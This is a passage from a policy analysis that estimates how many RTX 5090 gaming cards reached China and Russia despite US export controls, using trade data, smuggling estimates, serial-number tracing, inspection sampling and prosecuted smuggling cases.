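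An add-in board is any graphics card that plugs into a computer. In a 2021 release that the hardware site TechPowerUp reposted, the firm said such boards go into desktop PCs, workstations, servers, mining farms and scientific instruments. The total therefore includes some professional cards but excludes graphics chips built into laptops. The firm's free summaries do not break the total down by model or country.

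Shipments also differ from sales to users, because a card counted in one quarter may reach its owner two quarters later. Shipments normally rise by 13.6 percent in the third quarter, but in 2026 they fell by 9.9 percent. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) reports that some buyers had bought early to avoid price increases and that PC makers had already rebuilt their stocks.

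The totals also don't show why buyers wanted the cards. High-end sales spiked in the second quarter of 2026 even though prices were rising. Peddie theorizes that consumers hurried to buy before prices rose further, but bulk buying for AI would produce the same pattern.

Nvidia's share of these boards is fairly certain. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Now Controls Over 90% Of PC Graphics Card Market* (2026) gives 94 percent for the second quarter of 2025, 92 percent for the third and 94 percent for the fourth. These are shares of each quarter's shipments, although HotHardware describes them as shares of all cards in the wild. Nvidia's share had fallen to about 89 percent by the third quarter of 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*.

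The share of top models is much harder to find. Average prices provide a rough check. The market was worth $8.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $733 per board. If RTX 5090s sold for $2,000 and all other boards averaged $600, the RTX 5090's share, *s*, follows from:

2,000*s* + 600(1 − *s*) = 733, so *s* ≈ 9.5%

If the other boards averaged $700, the share would be only 2.6 percent. A modest error in their average price thus changes the estimated share almost fourfold, and selling prices often differ from launch prices.

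Valve, which runs the Steam games store, publishes a monthly survey of its users' hardware, including their graphics cards by model. The survey is useful for tracking gamers' cards, but hardly anyone runs Steam on a training server, so it misses the cards that matter most for monitoring.

### Revenue by region

Nvidia's revenue by region does not show how many consumer cards are sold in each country, because it covers all of the company's products. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed $17.1 billion of its $130.5 billion revenue to China, including Hong Kong. Gaming brought in only about $11.4 billion worldwide, and the report does not divide this by country.

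Nvidia also assigned each sale to the customer's billing address. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of revenue on this basis, but shipments there made up less than 2 percent of revenue. Nvidia said customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing, while the goods are almost always shipped elsewhere.

For gaming cards, the billing address is an even worse guide to the destination. Nvidia sells most of its gaming chips to board makers, such as Asus and MSI in Taiwan or Colorful in China. These companies build the cards and sell them to distributors, who sell them to shops. A chip billed to Taipei may go into a card at a factory in Guangdong and end up in a PC in Texas, while one billed to Hong Kong may also end up in Texas or may never leave China. Revenue by region therefore cannot show how many gaming cards a country received.

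### Customs codes

Customs agencies classify goods with the Harmonized System, a shared list of six-digit codes to which each country can add further digits. No six-digit code is specific to graphics cards. Depending on the country and the product, they can appear under several:

| Code | Graphics hardware it can cover | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| 8473.30 | Finished cards, as computer parts | Motherboards, memory modules, cases |
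| 8471.80 | Finished cards, as separate computer units | Other add-on units for computers |
| 8471.50 | Cards already installed in servers | Servers and processing units without GPUs |
| 8542.31 | Bare GPU chips | Processors and controllers for phones, cars and appliances |

The US Trade Representative, for example, put graphics cards under 8473.30 when it exempted them from tariffs on Chinese goods.

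Analysts tracking AI hardware therefore have to use proxy trade codes. The Observatory of Economic Complexity (OEC), a trade-data site, uses 8542.31 for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) puts world imports in 2023 at $304 billion under the first code and $35 billion under the second. A shipment of 100,000 RTX 5090s, worth $200 million at $2,000 each, would be less than 0.1 percent of the first total and about 0.6 percent of the second. It would not be noticeable in either total, but it might stand out in the monthly trade between two small countries.

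News reports often drop these qualifications. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) took its headline figure from another news site, which took it from a social media post about Taiwanese trade statistics. The article later describes Taiwan's exports to Malaysia as "computer systems", a category that can include machines with no Nvidia GPU. It gives $2.40 billion for March 2025, while Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives $1.87 billion, also from Taiwan's trade administration. The two may have used different product groups, or one may have used a revised figure. Both report a steep rise, which is probably real, but neither figure can be converted into a number of GPUs.

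Even national totals can be far too low. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, calculated that the United States must import around 15 percent of the world's chip production on net. Yet recorded US chip imports in 2023 were only $40 billion, or 3 percent of world imports, according to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025). Much of the difference is probably chips that arrive inside phones, computers and other products, which are recorded under their own codes. Similarly, a graphics card imported inside a finished gaming PC is not recorded as a graphics card.

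### From customs value to a number of cards

Once an analyst has a value for one code and one pair of countries, the conversion is:

cards = declared value × share that is graphics cards × share of that from the model ÷ declared value per card

Suppose a country records $500 million of imports under 8473.30. An analyst might guess that graphics cards make up 40 percent of this, that RTX 5090s make up 25 percent of the graphics cards by value, and that importers declare them at $2,000 each. That gives 25,000 cards. Shares of 20 and 10 percent and a declared value of $3,000 would give about 3,300, while shares of 60 and 40 percent and a declared value of $1,800 would give about 67,000. This twentyfold range comes entirely from the three guesses, since the customs value is the same each time.

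Weight data can narrow the range, because many countries publish the net weight of imports next to their value. If a top gaming card weighs about 2 kilograms and costs $2,000, it is worth about $1,000 per kilogram, far more than a computer case or a power supply. A rise in value per kilogram under 8473.30 suggests that more of the trade consists of expensive boards, though expensive memory modules can have the same effect. Records of individual shipments, which commercial data firms sell for some countries, are more useful because they often include a product description.

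### Mirror statistics

Trade between two countries is normally recorded by one as an export and by the other as an import. Analysts compare these mirror statistics to find goods that one side missed or recorded differently. The two figures rarely match exactly. Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values do not, so import values tend to be higher, often by up to 10 percent.

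*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) reports a far larger gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Freight could explain perhaps $60 million of the $3.2 billion difference.

Smuggling is one explanation that fits the incentives. Someone who breaks US or Malaysian rules has a reason to hide the goods when they leave Malaysia, but less reason to hide them when they arrive in China. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there.

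The gap could also have an innocent explanation, because importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the destination they know of. If a Malaysian factory sends servers to a warehouse in Singapore, and a trader there sells them to Shanghai, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. To rule this out, an analyst would have to check whether Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to account for the gap. Hong Kong complicates many such comparisons. AEI notes that UN trade data list it separately from China, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong on its way to Shenzhen counts as an export twice.

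Mirror statistics also fail when traders declare goods as something else. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers with AI chips on their way from one Asian country to another. The paperwork described them as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If customs at both ends receives the same false description, the two countries' records match, and comparing them doesn't reveal the chips.

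The method works best for large totals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a tool, launched in October 2026, that estimates each country's share of AI chips from customs records and domestic production data. It puts 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. These figures mostly reflect servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. A comparable estimate for gaming cards would be far less certain, because they are much cheaper and share customs codes with ordinary computer parts.

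### Flows to Russia since 2022

Shipments to Russia are harder to estimate than shipments to China in one respect, because Russia's customs service stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in spring 2022. Analysts can no longer compare Russia's reported imports with its partners' reported exports, so they rely on the partners' figures or on shipment records that data firms obtain and sell.

Nikkei Asia used such records in a 2023 investigation of chip imports worth at least $100,000 per transaction. Between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the end of that year, it found 2,358 transactions, worth at least $740 million in total, in products labeled as coming from US chipmakers. About three-quarters of these shipments, worth about $570 million, came from Hong Kong or mainland China. Comparable shipments from Hong Kong and mainland China were worth $51 million in the same period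 of 2021.

Partner statistics show a similar shift on a smaller scale. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Kazakhstan's exports of advanced chips to Russia rose from $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022. That is about a three-hundredfold increase, but $3.7 million would buy fewer than 2,000 RTX 5090s. Some trade probably goes unrecorded, because Kazakhstan belongs to a customs union with Russia and goods can cross the border without an ordinary customs declaration.

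When a customs code is too broad to identify a product, the value per item can help. In 2024, Bloomberg found that an Indian company had exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia for $300 million between April and August. That is about $270,000 per server, many times the price of an ordinary one, and the model can hold eight H100s. An analyst could similarly look for gaming cards by searching shipment records for boards declared at around $2,000 each.

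None of these figures is for gaming cards alone, and they cannot be converted into a number of RTX 4090s or 5090s. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that smuggling of Nvidia chips to Russia has continued. New RTX 5090s have almost no legal route into Russia, so an estimate for Russia, unlike one for China, does not need to separate legal imports from diverted ones.

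### Cards assembled in China

Customs data have a further gap for gaming cards because many board makers assemble them in mainland China. The GPU chip enters China as a bare component under HS code 8542.31, and workers mount it on a circuit board with memory and a cooler. If the finished card is sold to a Chinese buyer rather than exported, no customs agency records the import of a graphics card.

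Chinese factories that build for export can normally import parts duty-free if they export the product. To sell it in China, they have to declare the sale and pay the duty. A lawful domestic sale should therefore appear in Chinese records, but US agencies and outside researchers cannot see those records. Some cards also leave for Hong Kong and come back. Such goods are recorded in China's trade statistics as imports from China itself, so that category is worth checking under HS code 8473.30.

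In principle there is a simple test, because every card contains exactly one GPU:

cards that stay = chips that arrive − cards that leave − chips in stock or scrap

Nvidia knows how many chips it sends to each board maker, and the board makers know how many cards they export. The difficulty is that even a small percentage error in these counts can amount to many cards. If factories in China assemble 600,000 RTX 5090s in a year and their export count is off by 2 percent, the error is 12,000 cards, almost two-thirds of the 18,400 needed to train a GPT-4-class model in 100 days.

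Some assembly has moved out of China since 2023 to avoid US tariffs and export controls. PC Partner, the group behind the Zotac and Inno3D brands, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to Singapore in 2024 and set up production in Indonesia. But the US Trade Representative extended the tariff exemption for graphics cards several times, which suggests that many cards still came from China. Board makers do not publish output by model and factory, so outsiders cannot say with confidence how much production has moved. The public evidence is consistent with anything from a small part to well over half of the production of top cards having left China.

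### A worked balance for the RTX 5090 in China, 2025

The supply figures and the assembly problem together allow an estimate of how many RTX 5090s reached users or sellers in mainland China in 2025, legally or not. The estimate excludes the RTX 5090 D, a slower version that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The original 5090 D has a TPP of about 4,750, just under the threshold of 4,800. An estimate of China's total training capacity would have to include those cards.

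The "low" column holds the values that lead to fewer cards.

| Term | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics boards shipped worldwide | 43.0 million | 44.8 million | 46.0 million | Peddie's total, with an assumed margin |
| Nvidia's share | 92% | 93% | 94% | HotHardware's quarterly figures |
| RTX 5090s as a share of Nvidia's boards | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | Assumed, guided by the average-price calculation |
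| Share of RTX 5090s assembled in mainland China | 30% | 60% | 85% | Assumed |
| Share of those that stayed in China or came back | 2% | 8% | 30% | Assumed |
| Share of cards assembled elsewhere that reached China | 1% | 4% | 10% | Assumed |
| Share of cards in China that left again | 20% | 10% | 0% | Assumed |

The 30 percent in the fifth row is roughly what one would expect if board makers sold to Chinese customers as freely as to anyone else. The 2 percent is based on the assumption that almost all cards built for export leave the country.

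With the central values, Nvidia's partners shipped about 1.04 million RTX 5090s:

44.8 million × 0.93 × 0.025 ≈ 1.04 million

Factories in China assembled 625,000 of the cards, and 8 percent of those, or 50,000, stayed in the country. Of the 417,000 assembled elsewhere, 4 percent, or about 16,700, reached China. Subtracting the 10 percent of this combined total that left again gives an estimate of about 60,000 cards.

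The next table changes one term at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Term changed | Result with low value | Result with high value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of China-assembled cards that stayed | 26,000 | 184,000 |
| RTX 5090s as a share of Nvidia's boards | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| Share of cards assembled elsewhere that reached China | 49,000 | 82,000 |
| Share assembled in China | 49,000 | 69,000 |
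| Share that left again | 53,000 | 67,000 |
| Graphics boards shipped worldwide | 58,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia's share | 59,000 | 61,000 |

The share of China-assembled cards that stayed in the country is by far the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate, especially at the high end, followed by the RTX 5090's share of production. Worldwide shipments and Nvidia's market share have published figures, and better data on either would hardly improve the estimate. Board makers' factory and export records would improve it most.

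Setting every term to its low value gives about 4,100 cards, and setting every term to its high value gives about 584,000. The seven assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the combined range is roughly 17,000 to 235,000.

At the central estimate, one owner would need 31 percent of the year's cards to reach the 18,400 required for a 100-day run. At the high end of 235,000 cards, 8 percent would be enough. At the low end of 17,000, a run using every card in the country would take slightly longer than 100 days. The balance cannot rule out a large training run, but it suggests that in 2025 a buyer would have needed a conspicuously large share of the supply, unless the true number is near the top of the range.

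### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) addresses a similar problem for data-center GPUs. It starts from known smuggling cases and estimates how much they miss, rather than starting from shipments or customs data. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers hardware that physically entered China and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

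Epoch made two estimates of the same quantity. The first measures diversion, the point where chips leave lawful supply chains. Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that total. Epoch then lowered the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undiscovered cases.

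The increase depends on the detection rate, for which Epoch used a median of about 25 percent. Epoch based this partly on evidence that investigators find about 25 percent of tax evasion cases and 33 percent of corporate fraud cases. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent. A rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent, and Epoch writes that the evidence does not allow a confident choice between them. The median diversion estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

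The second estimate is based on resale inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then scaled up the result because some buyers arrange their own imports and bypass these sellers. This estimate has a median of 700,000.

This part builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied that around 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a seller can easily list stock that does not exist.

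Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging simulated values from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Epoch acknowledges that averaging narrows the range. The narrower range is reasonable if the two estimates' errors are independent, but both rely on some of the same news reports, so the true range of uncertainty is probably wider than the published one.

For 2024, Epoch estimated 169,000 smuggled chips and CNAS estimated 136,000, each well within the other's range. The gap is larger in H100-equivalents, 159,000 against 103,000, because Epoch assumed that more of the chips were recent models. Epoch took several of its assumptions from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the estimates were independent.

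Epoch's tables of cases list A100s, H100s and B200s, which are all data-center GPUs, and no gaming cards. The method would be hard to apply to gaming cards. There are so few public cases of gaming-card diversion that dividing their number by any detection rate would give an estimate near zero. But the lack of cases may only mean that prosecutors and reporters concentrate on servers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

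On the resale side, an estimate based on the number of sellers would be far too high. Reporters can count sellers of H100s because few of them trade openly, but thousands of ordinary shops in China sell graphics cards. An RTX 5090 on sale in Shenzhen may have arrived under a license exception, and the listing would not show it. An analyst would therefore have to subtract lawful imports. BIS could do this using the notifications it receives for those imports, but outside researchers could not, because BIS generally has to keep the notifications confidential. The analyst would also need to avoid counting a used card again each time it is resold.

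The last change is to the unit. Epoch converts chips to H100-equivalents by their dense 8-bit speed, and *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, does the same. By this measure an RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 of an H100, twice as much as it does by 16-bit training speed.

The worked balance's central estimate of 60,000 RTX 5090s equals about 25,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's measure, or 4 percent of Epoch's median for smuggled chips. The range of 17,000 to 235,000 cards corresponds to between 1 and 15 percent. These figures cover one model in one year and may include cards that arrived legally, while Epoch's estimate covers only smuggled chips through 2025. RTX 4090s and earlier imports would add to the total for gaming cards. Raising Epoch's median by a tenth would take about 156,000 RTX 5090s, more than two and a half times the central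 estimate.

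## Tracing cards from the manufacturer to the buyer

The estimate of about 60,000 RTX 5090s in China in 2025 does not show who owns them, but company records could show part of this. Every card leaves the factory with a serial number, and several companies usually handle it before it reaches a user. If one buyer is collecting thousands of cards, some of those companies probably have the invoices. But many firms in several countries hold the records, which become less complete the closer a card gets to its user.

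### What each company records

Each GPU chip that Nvidia sells to a board maker has a permanent identification number that software can read. The board maker prints its own serial number on the finished card and the box. It also tests the card before packing it, so it is the company most likely to be able to match the two numbers.

Distributors buy cards by the pallet and commonly report their sales to the manufacturer, which uses the reports to plan production and pay rebates. A shop keeps a receipt, and also has the customer's name if they pay by bank card or order online. There is usually no record of the GPU after that unless its owner registers it, makes a warranty claim or advertises it for resale.

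| Who holds the record | What it contains | Can BIS obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips sold to each board maker, by model and date | Yes |
| Board maker | Serial numbers, shipments to distributors, warranty claims | Often only with the company's cooperation, since most are in Asia |
| Distributor | Sales to shops and PC builders, sometimes by serial number | Yes in the United States, elsewhere only with cooperation |
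| Exporter or freight company | Export filing, invoice, bill of lading | Yes for goods that leave the United States |
| Shop | Receipt and payment details, sometimes a serial number | Yes in the United States, usually as part of an investigation |
| Owner | Proof of purchase, if the owner kept it | Rarely |

BIS can demand export records from companies in the United States and issue subpoenas. It also requires foreign firms to keep records when they resell controlled US goods, but it has little power to make a distributor in Shenzhen hand them over. Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without Beijing's approval. Nvidia has more leverage because it could stop supplying chips to a board maker that refused to share its records.

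Export filings are the one record that goes to the US government automatically. According to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS special agent, an exporter or its freight agent must file electronically for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need an export license. At its launch price of $1,999, a single RTX 5090 bound for a country with no license requirement needed no filing. By October 2026 the card usually cost more than $7,000, according to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*, so even one card is now well above the $2,500 threshold.

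These filings cover only goods that leave the United States, so they do not include a card shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a distributor in Malaysia.

### Tracing a card backward

Serial numbers are most useful once a card has turned up somewhere unexpected. Suppose an investigator records 40 serial numbers from RTX 5090s on sale in Shenzhen. The board makers look them up and find that 30 went to the same distributor in Singapore. One such card could have been resold second-hand, but 30 would be a strong lead. The trace identifies the last company that documented the cards, and investigators can then ask it about its customers.

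The method fails when someone removes or covers the label. It also fails when a Chinese workshop rebuilds a card by moving the chip to a new board and throwing the old board away. The chip's own number should still be there, but an investigator has to run the card to read it. BIS would still have to compare the serial number with exporters' paperwork to check whether the card entered China lawfully.

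Warranty claims can show where a card is now. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) cites reseller data in which about 2.5 percent of consumer GPUs fail each year. At that rate, a cluster of 18,400 RTX 5090s would have 460 failures a year, and constant training would probably cause more. If the owner sent in a tenth of the broken cards, the board makers would receive dozens of claims a year from one address. But an owner who knows the cards arrived illegally has a good reason not to file claims, so a lack of claims is poor evidence that no cluster exists.

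### Checks by sellers

BIS publishes a list of warning signs, which it calls red flags, and expects exporters to resolve them before they ship. The general list includes these:

- The customer is reluctant to explain what the goods are for.
- The product does not fit the customer's line of business.
- The customer has little or no business background.
- The customer offers cash for an expensive item that companies normally finance.
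- The customer declines routine installation, training or maintenance.
- A freight forwarder is the final destination.

In May 2025, BIS added warning signs specific to advanced chips, such as a customer who began buying them only after the October 2022 controls or a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run them.

Most of these signs are useful for screening companies but not gamers, because an ordinary gamer who buys an RTX 5090 has no business background, may pay cash and will decline a maintenance contract. For gaming cards, the useful signs concern quantity and destination, such as a small firm that orders 500 cards or a delivery address that belongs to a freight company.

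IAPS has proposed that BIS make due diligence a condition of its license exceptions. At present, an exporter who ignores a red flag risks a penalty if the goods are diverted, because BIS can treat the exporter as having known about the diversion. Under the proposal, an exporter who skipped the checks could not use the exception, even if nothing went wrong. This would be easier to enforce, since BIS would only need to show that the checks were missing. It would do little about domestic sales, because a shop that sells a card in Ohio isn't exporting it and needs no exception.

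CNAS suggested something similar for high-volume exports of AI chips. BIS would presume approval, but the exporter would have to take steps such as visiting the buyer's site, having staff in the United States approve the sale, and requiring the buyer by contract to get any necessary BIS license before reselling. These steps are reasonable for a customer who orders thousands of GPUs, but a site visit could cost more than a single gaming card.

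In July 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had shortened the list under pressure from Washington, sent inspectors to customers and phoned others to check whether their businesses were genuine. The report concerned AI chips, so it doesn't show that Nvidia checks the shops and distributors that sell gaming cards. A shorter list makes each remaining customer easier to watch, but it may also push genuine small buyers toward resellers, whom Nvidia knows less about.

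### The Micro Center declaration

In autumn 2026 these checks reached individual shoppers in the United States, when Micro Center, a chain of computer stores, began asking RTX 5090 buyers to sign a declaration. The fullest account comes from a Reddit post by a customer who bought a ready-built PC with the card. According to TechSpot, the store scanned the customer's driver's license and asked for a name and phone number. The customer had to confirm that the PC was for personal or business use in the United States, or name the actual user, and promise that it would not leave the country. A store manager said the process was two days old. *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (Morales, 2026) reports that buyers must also disclose where they will install the card.

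It is unclear from accounts of the declaration whether Micro Center records the card's serial number. TechSpot's description of the form includes no serial number, but the store could record one separately, since many retailers scan the serial numbers of expensive goods at the till to catch fraudulent returns. Until the company explains its practice, it is safest to assume that the form identifies the buyer and that any link to a particular card depends on the sales record.

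How useful the form is for tracing depends on that link. If police find an RTX 5090 in Shenzhen and the store has its serial number, they can find out who bought it. If the store has only a name and a date, they can at best list its customers. Ready-built PCs complicate this because the serial number on the outside of the box belongs to the PC, and the card inside has its own.

No federal rule appears to require the form. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) says it follows federal guidance against diversion but is not mandatory. That fits the export rules, which do not require a license for an ordinary sale inside the United States but do prohibit selling a controlled item knowing that someone is about to export it illegally. A signed declaration helps the store show that it had no such knowledge, which may be why Micro Center asks for one.

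### A registry with random inspections

Each of these companies sees only its own part of the chain. In 2023, CNAS proposed that BIS keep a central registry of exported AI chips and their owners. Owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Every two weeks, BIS would pick some chips at random and require their owners to present them for inspection at short notice.

To save money, owners could mail the chips to one of 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world. The deadline would be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China first. Staff would compare the chip's number with the registry, look for tampering, check where the package came from and return the chip within a day or two. If an owner failed to send a chip, BIS could investigate, visit the site or temporarily ban the owner from further purchases.

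Random sampling works because an inspector does not need to find every missing chip. If smugglers have diverted 5 percent of a large batch, each randomly chosen chip has a 95 percent chance of being where it should be. The chance that *n* checks in a row find nothing missing is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, this must be 5 percent or less:

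0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The inspector therefore needs 59 checks. This number barely changes with batch size when the batch is large, and it is the same for 10,000 chips as for a million. For a batch of only 200 with 10 missing, 51 checks are enough, because each chip the inspector finds raises the share of missing chips among those left to check.

CNAS used the same formula to calculate how many checks BIS would need to detect the diversion of 10,000 chips out of a million, or 1 percent. For 90 percent confidence, BIS would need 229 checks. To reach that confidence in every six-month period, it would need about 460 checks a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips.

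CNAS estimated that an inspection program would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. Almost all of the cost is fixed, mainly salaries, so the cost per inspection falls from about $21,800 to $2,400. CNAS says the $10–12 million program could handle 30,000 inspections a year, but at its figure of $200 for each additional inspection, that many would cost nearly $17 million. CNAS also proposed a pilot for under $1 million, which would use some of BIS's existing inspection visits. BIS made only about 1,000 such visits worldwide in 2021, so 59 checks at separate addresses would use 6 percent of a year's capacity.

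### Why sampling works better in data centers

The calculation assumes that a chip the owner cannot present for inspection has been diverted. This is nearly true in a data center, where the servers are in a known building, technicians regularly replace chips, and the operator keeps an inventory and would have to explain a missing chip. CNAS estimates that 13 to 100 of every 2,000 chips fail and need replacing each year, so removing one more for inspection is a small burden.

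Households are different. People sell their cards to strangers, give them to relatives, break them, move house and ignore official letters. Suppose 10 percent of honest owners could not or would not produce their cards. The inspector would then find missing cards even if nobody had diverted any:

| Share diverted | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a diverted card | Missing cards if nobody diverted any |
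|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 |
| 5% | 59 | 6 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 |

If a registry listed all 1.04 million RTX 5090s in the central estimate for 2025, and smugglers had diverted 18,400 of them (1.8 percent) to a training cluster, the formula would require only 168 checks. But the inspector would expect to find about 17 cards missing in those checks without any diversion and 19 or 20 with it, which is too small a difference to notice.

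Telling the two situations apart with a 5 percent risk of error either way would take about 4,100 checks. These would identify about 475 missing cards, of which only about 73 had been diverted, and BIS would have to question around 400 innocent households to find them. This assumes that BIS knows exactly how often honest buyers' cards are missing. If the true rate were 8 percent and BIS believed it was 10, the error would hide the diversion.

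CNAS designed its program for data centers and suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as they remain a small part of the market. That is probably the case for AI chips, but most gaming cards are bought one or two at a time, so the exemption would leave nearly all of them out of the program. Without it, BIS would be asking families to remove two-kilogram cards from their computers and mail them in.

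The registry would also go out of date. If 15 percent of owners sold their cards each year without reporting it, almost 40 percent of the entries would be wrong after three years.

Sampling is still useful in the gaming-card trade, further up the supply chain. An inspector can visit a PC builder, an internet-café chain or a cloud company that says it holds 2,000 RTX 5090s, pick about 59 serial numbers at random and ask to see those cards. An auditor could also sample 59 serial numbers from a distributor's sales and ask for the receipts, much as Aarne and Petrie suggested. A receipt shows that the distributor sold the card to a named buyer, but not where the card is now. In China, BIS can inspect only if the Chinese government cooperates, and electronic location checks might eventually allow some of this work to be done remotely.

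Even in a known building, an inspector could be shown fake servers. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers to China. The Justice Department alleges that they used "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". Counting machines would not reveal this, but comparing the chips' own numbers with the registry could. The inspector must also choose which machines to open, because a sample chosen by the owner would not be random.

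### How known cases came to light

Three US prosecutions give some idea of which records matter in practice. Only the first involves gaming cards for certain.

| Case | Legal status | Hardware | Main evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Two people charged in August 2025 | H100s and RTX 4090s | An unconfirmed delivery, payments from China and Hong Kong, messages on seized phones |
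| Texas network | One man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; two others charged | A100s, H100s and H200s | Information about pallets in a warehouse, an undercover visit, false export filings |
| EarthMade Computer, California | Owner charged in September 2026 | Servers with US-made GPUs | Payments from shipping companies, a statement to a Malaysian official |

Prosecutors accuse two people of using their company, ALX Solutions, to export GPUs to China without a license from October 2022 to July 2025. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the listed recipients had paid ALX, but companies in Hong Kong and China had, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. ALX was also founded shortly after the controls took effect, which is one of the patterns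 BIS now warns about.

The affidavit in the case lists PNY GeForce RTX 4090s alongside H100s, according to a Reuters report in The Sun Malaysia. It also describes a 2023 invoice for $28.5 million to a customer in Singapore. US export control officers there could not confirm that the goods had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the address given. BIS could make the same kind of check on a bulk shipment of gaming cards. But prosecutors say the exports went on until July 2025, so the check on the 2023 sale either came late or failed to stop the trade. The published accounts do not give the number of RTX 4090s, so the case does not show how common such shipments are.

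In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in payments came from China.

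Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 of these GPUs from the computer maker Lenovo. According to The Wire China, Lenovo described the deal as an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who "falsified their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances". Lenovo has an interest in presenting itself as deceived, though nothing in the court documents suggests that it took part. If its account is right, a large company obtained written assurances for a $160 million order and was still deceived, so a form signed in a shop is unlikely to stop a determined smuggler.

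O'Neill's complaint concerns another defendant, Fanyue Gong, who has been charged but not convicted. In May 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent went there two days later and saw workers covering the Nvidia labels with those of a brand that does not seem to exist. Agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million.

They appear to have worked through the paperwork only then. Since March, a shipping company had been filing exports of "adapters" with no license or control number, listing an air-freight facility near Toronto airport as the final destination. The US seller on the filings gave an address in a co-working space where nobody had heard of the seller. The filings helped O'Neill explain the scheme but had not alerted anyone to it. Harmless electronics are also exported as adapters, so a computer search for such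 filings would produce many false alarms unless it looked for several oddities together.

EarthMade's owner, Greg Lui, faces three charges over more than $300 million worth of servers. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege Lui and others bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. EarthMade received $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, which normally charge for moving goods and do not buy them. In one transaction, 27 servers worth $7.6 million went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that they had gone on to a buyer in China.

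It is unclear whether this case involved gaming cards, and the case should not count as evidence that smugglers shipped RTX 5090s. Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named*, reports that both models appear in it, but Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025, after the alleged shipments. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes the goods as high-end servers. Those in the Kuala Lumpur shipment cost about $280,000 each, a typical price for machines with eight data-center GPUs. Prosecutors may have named the cards only as examples of controlled products.

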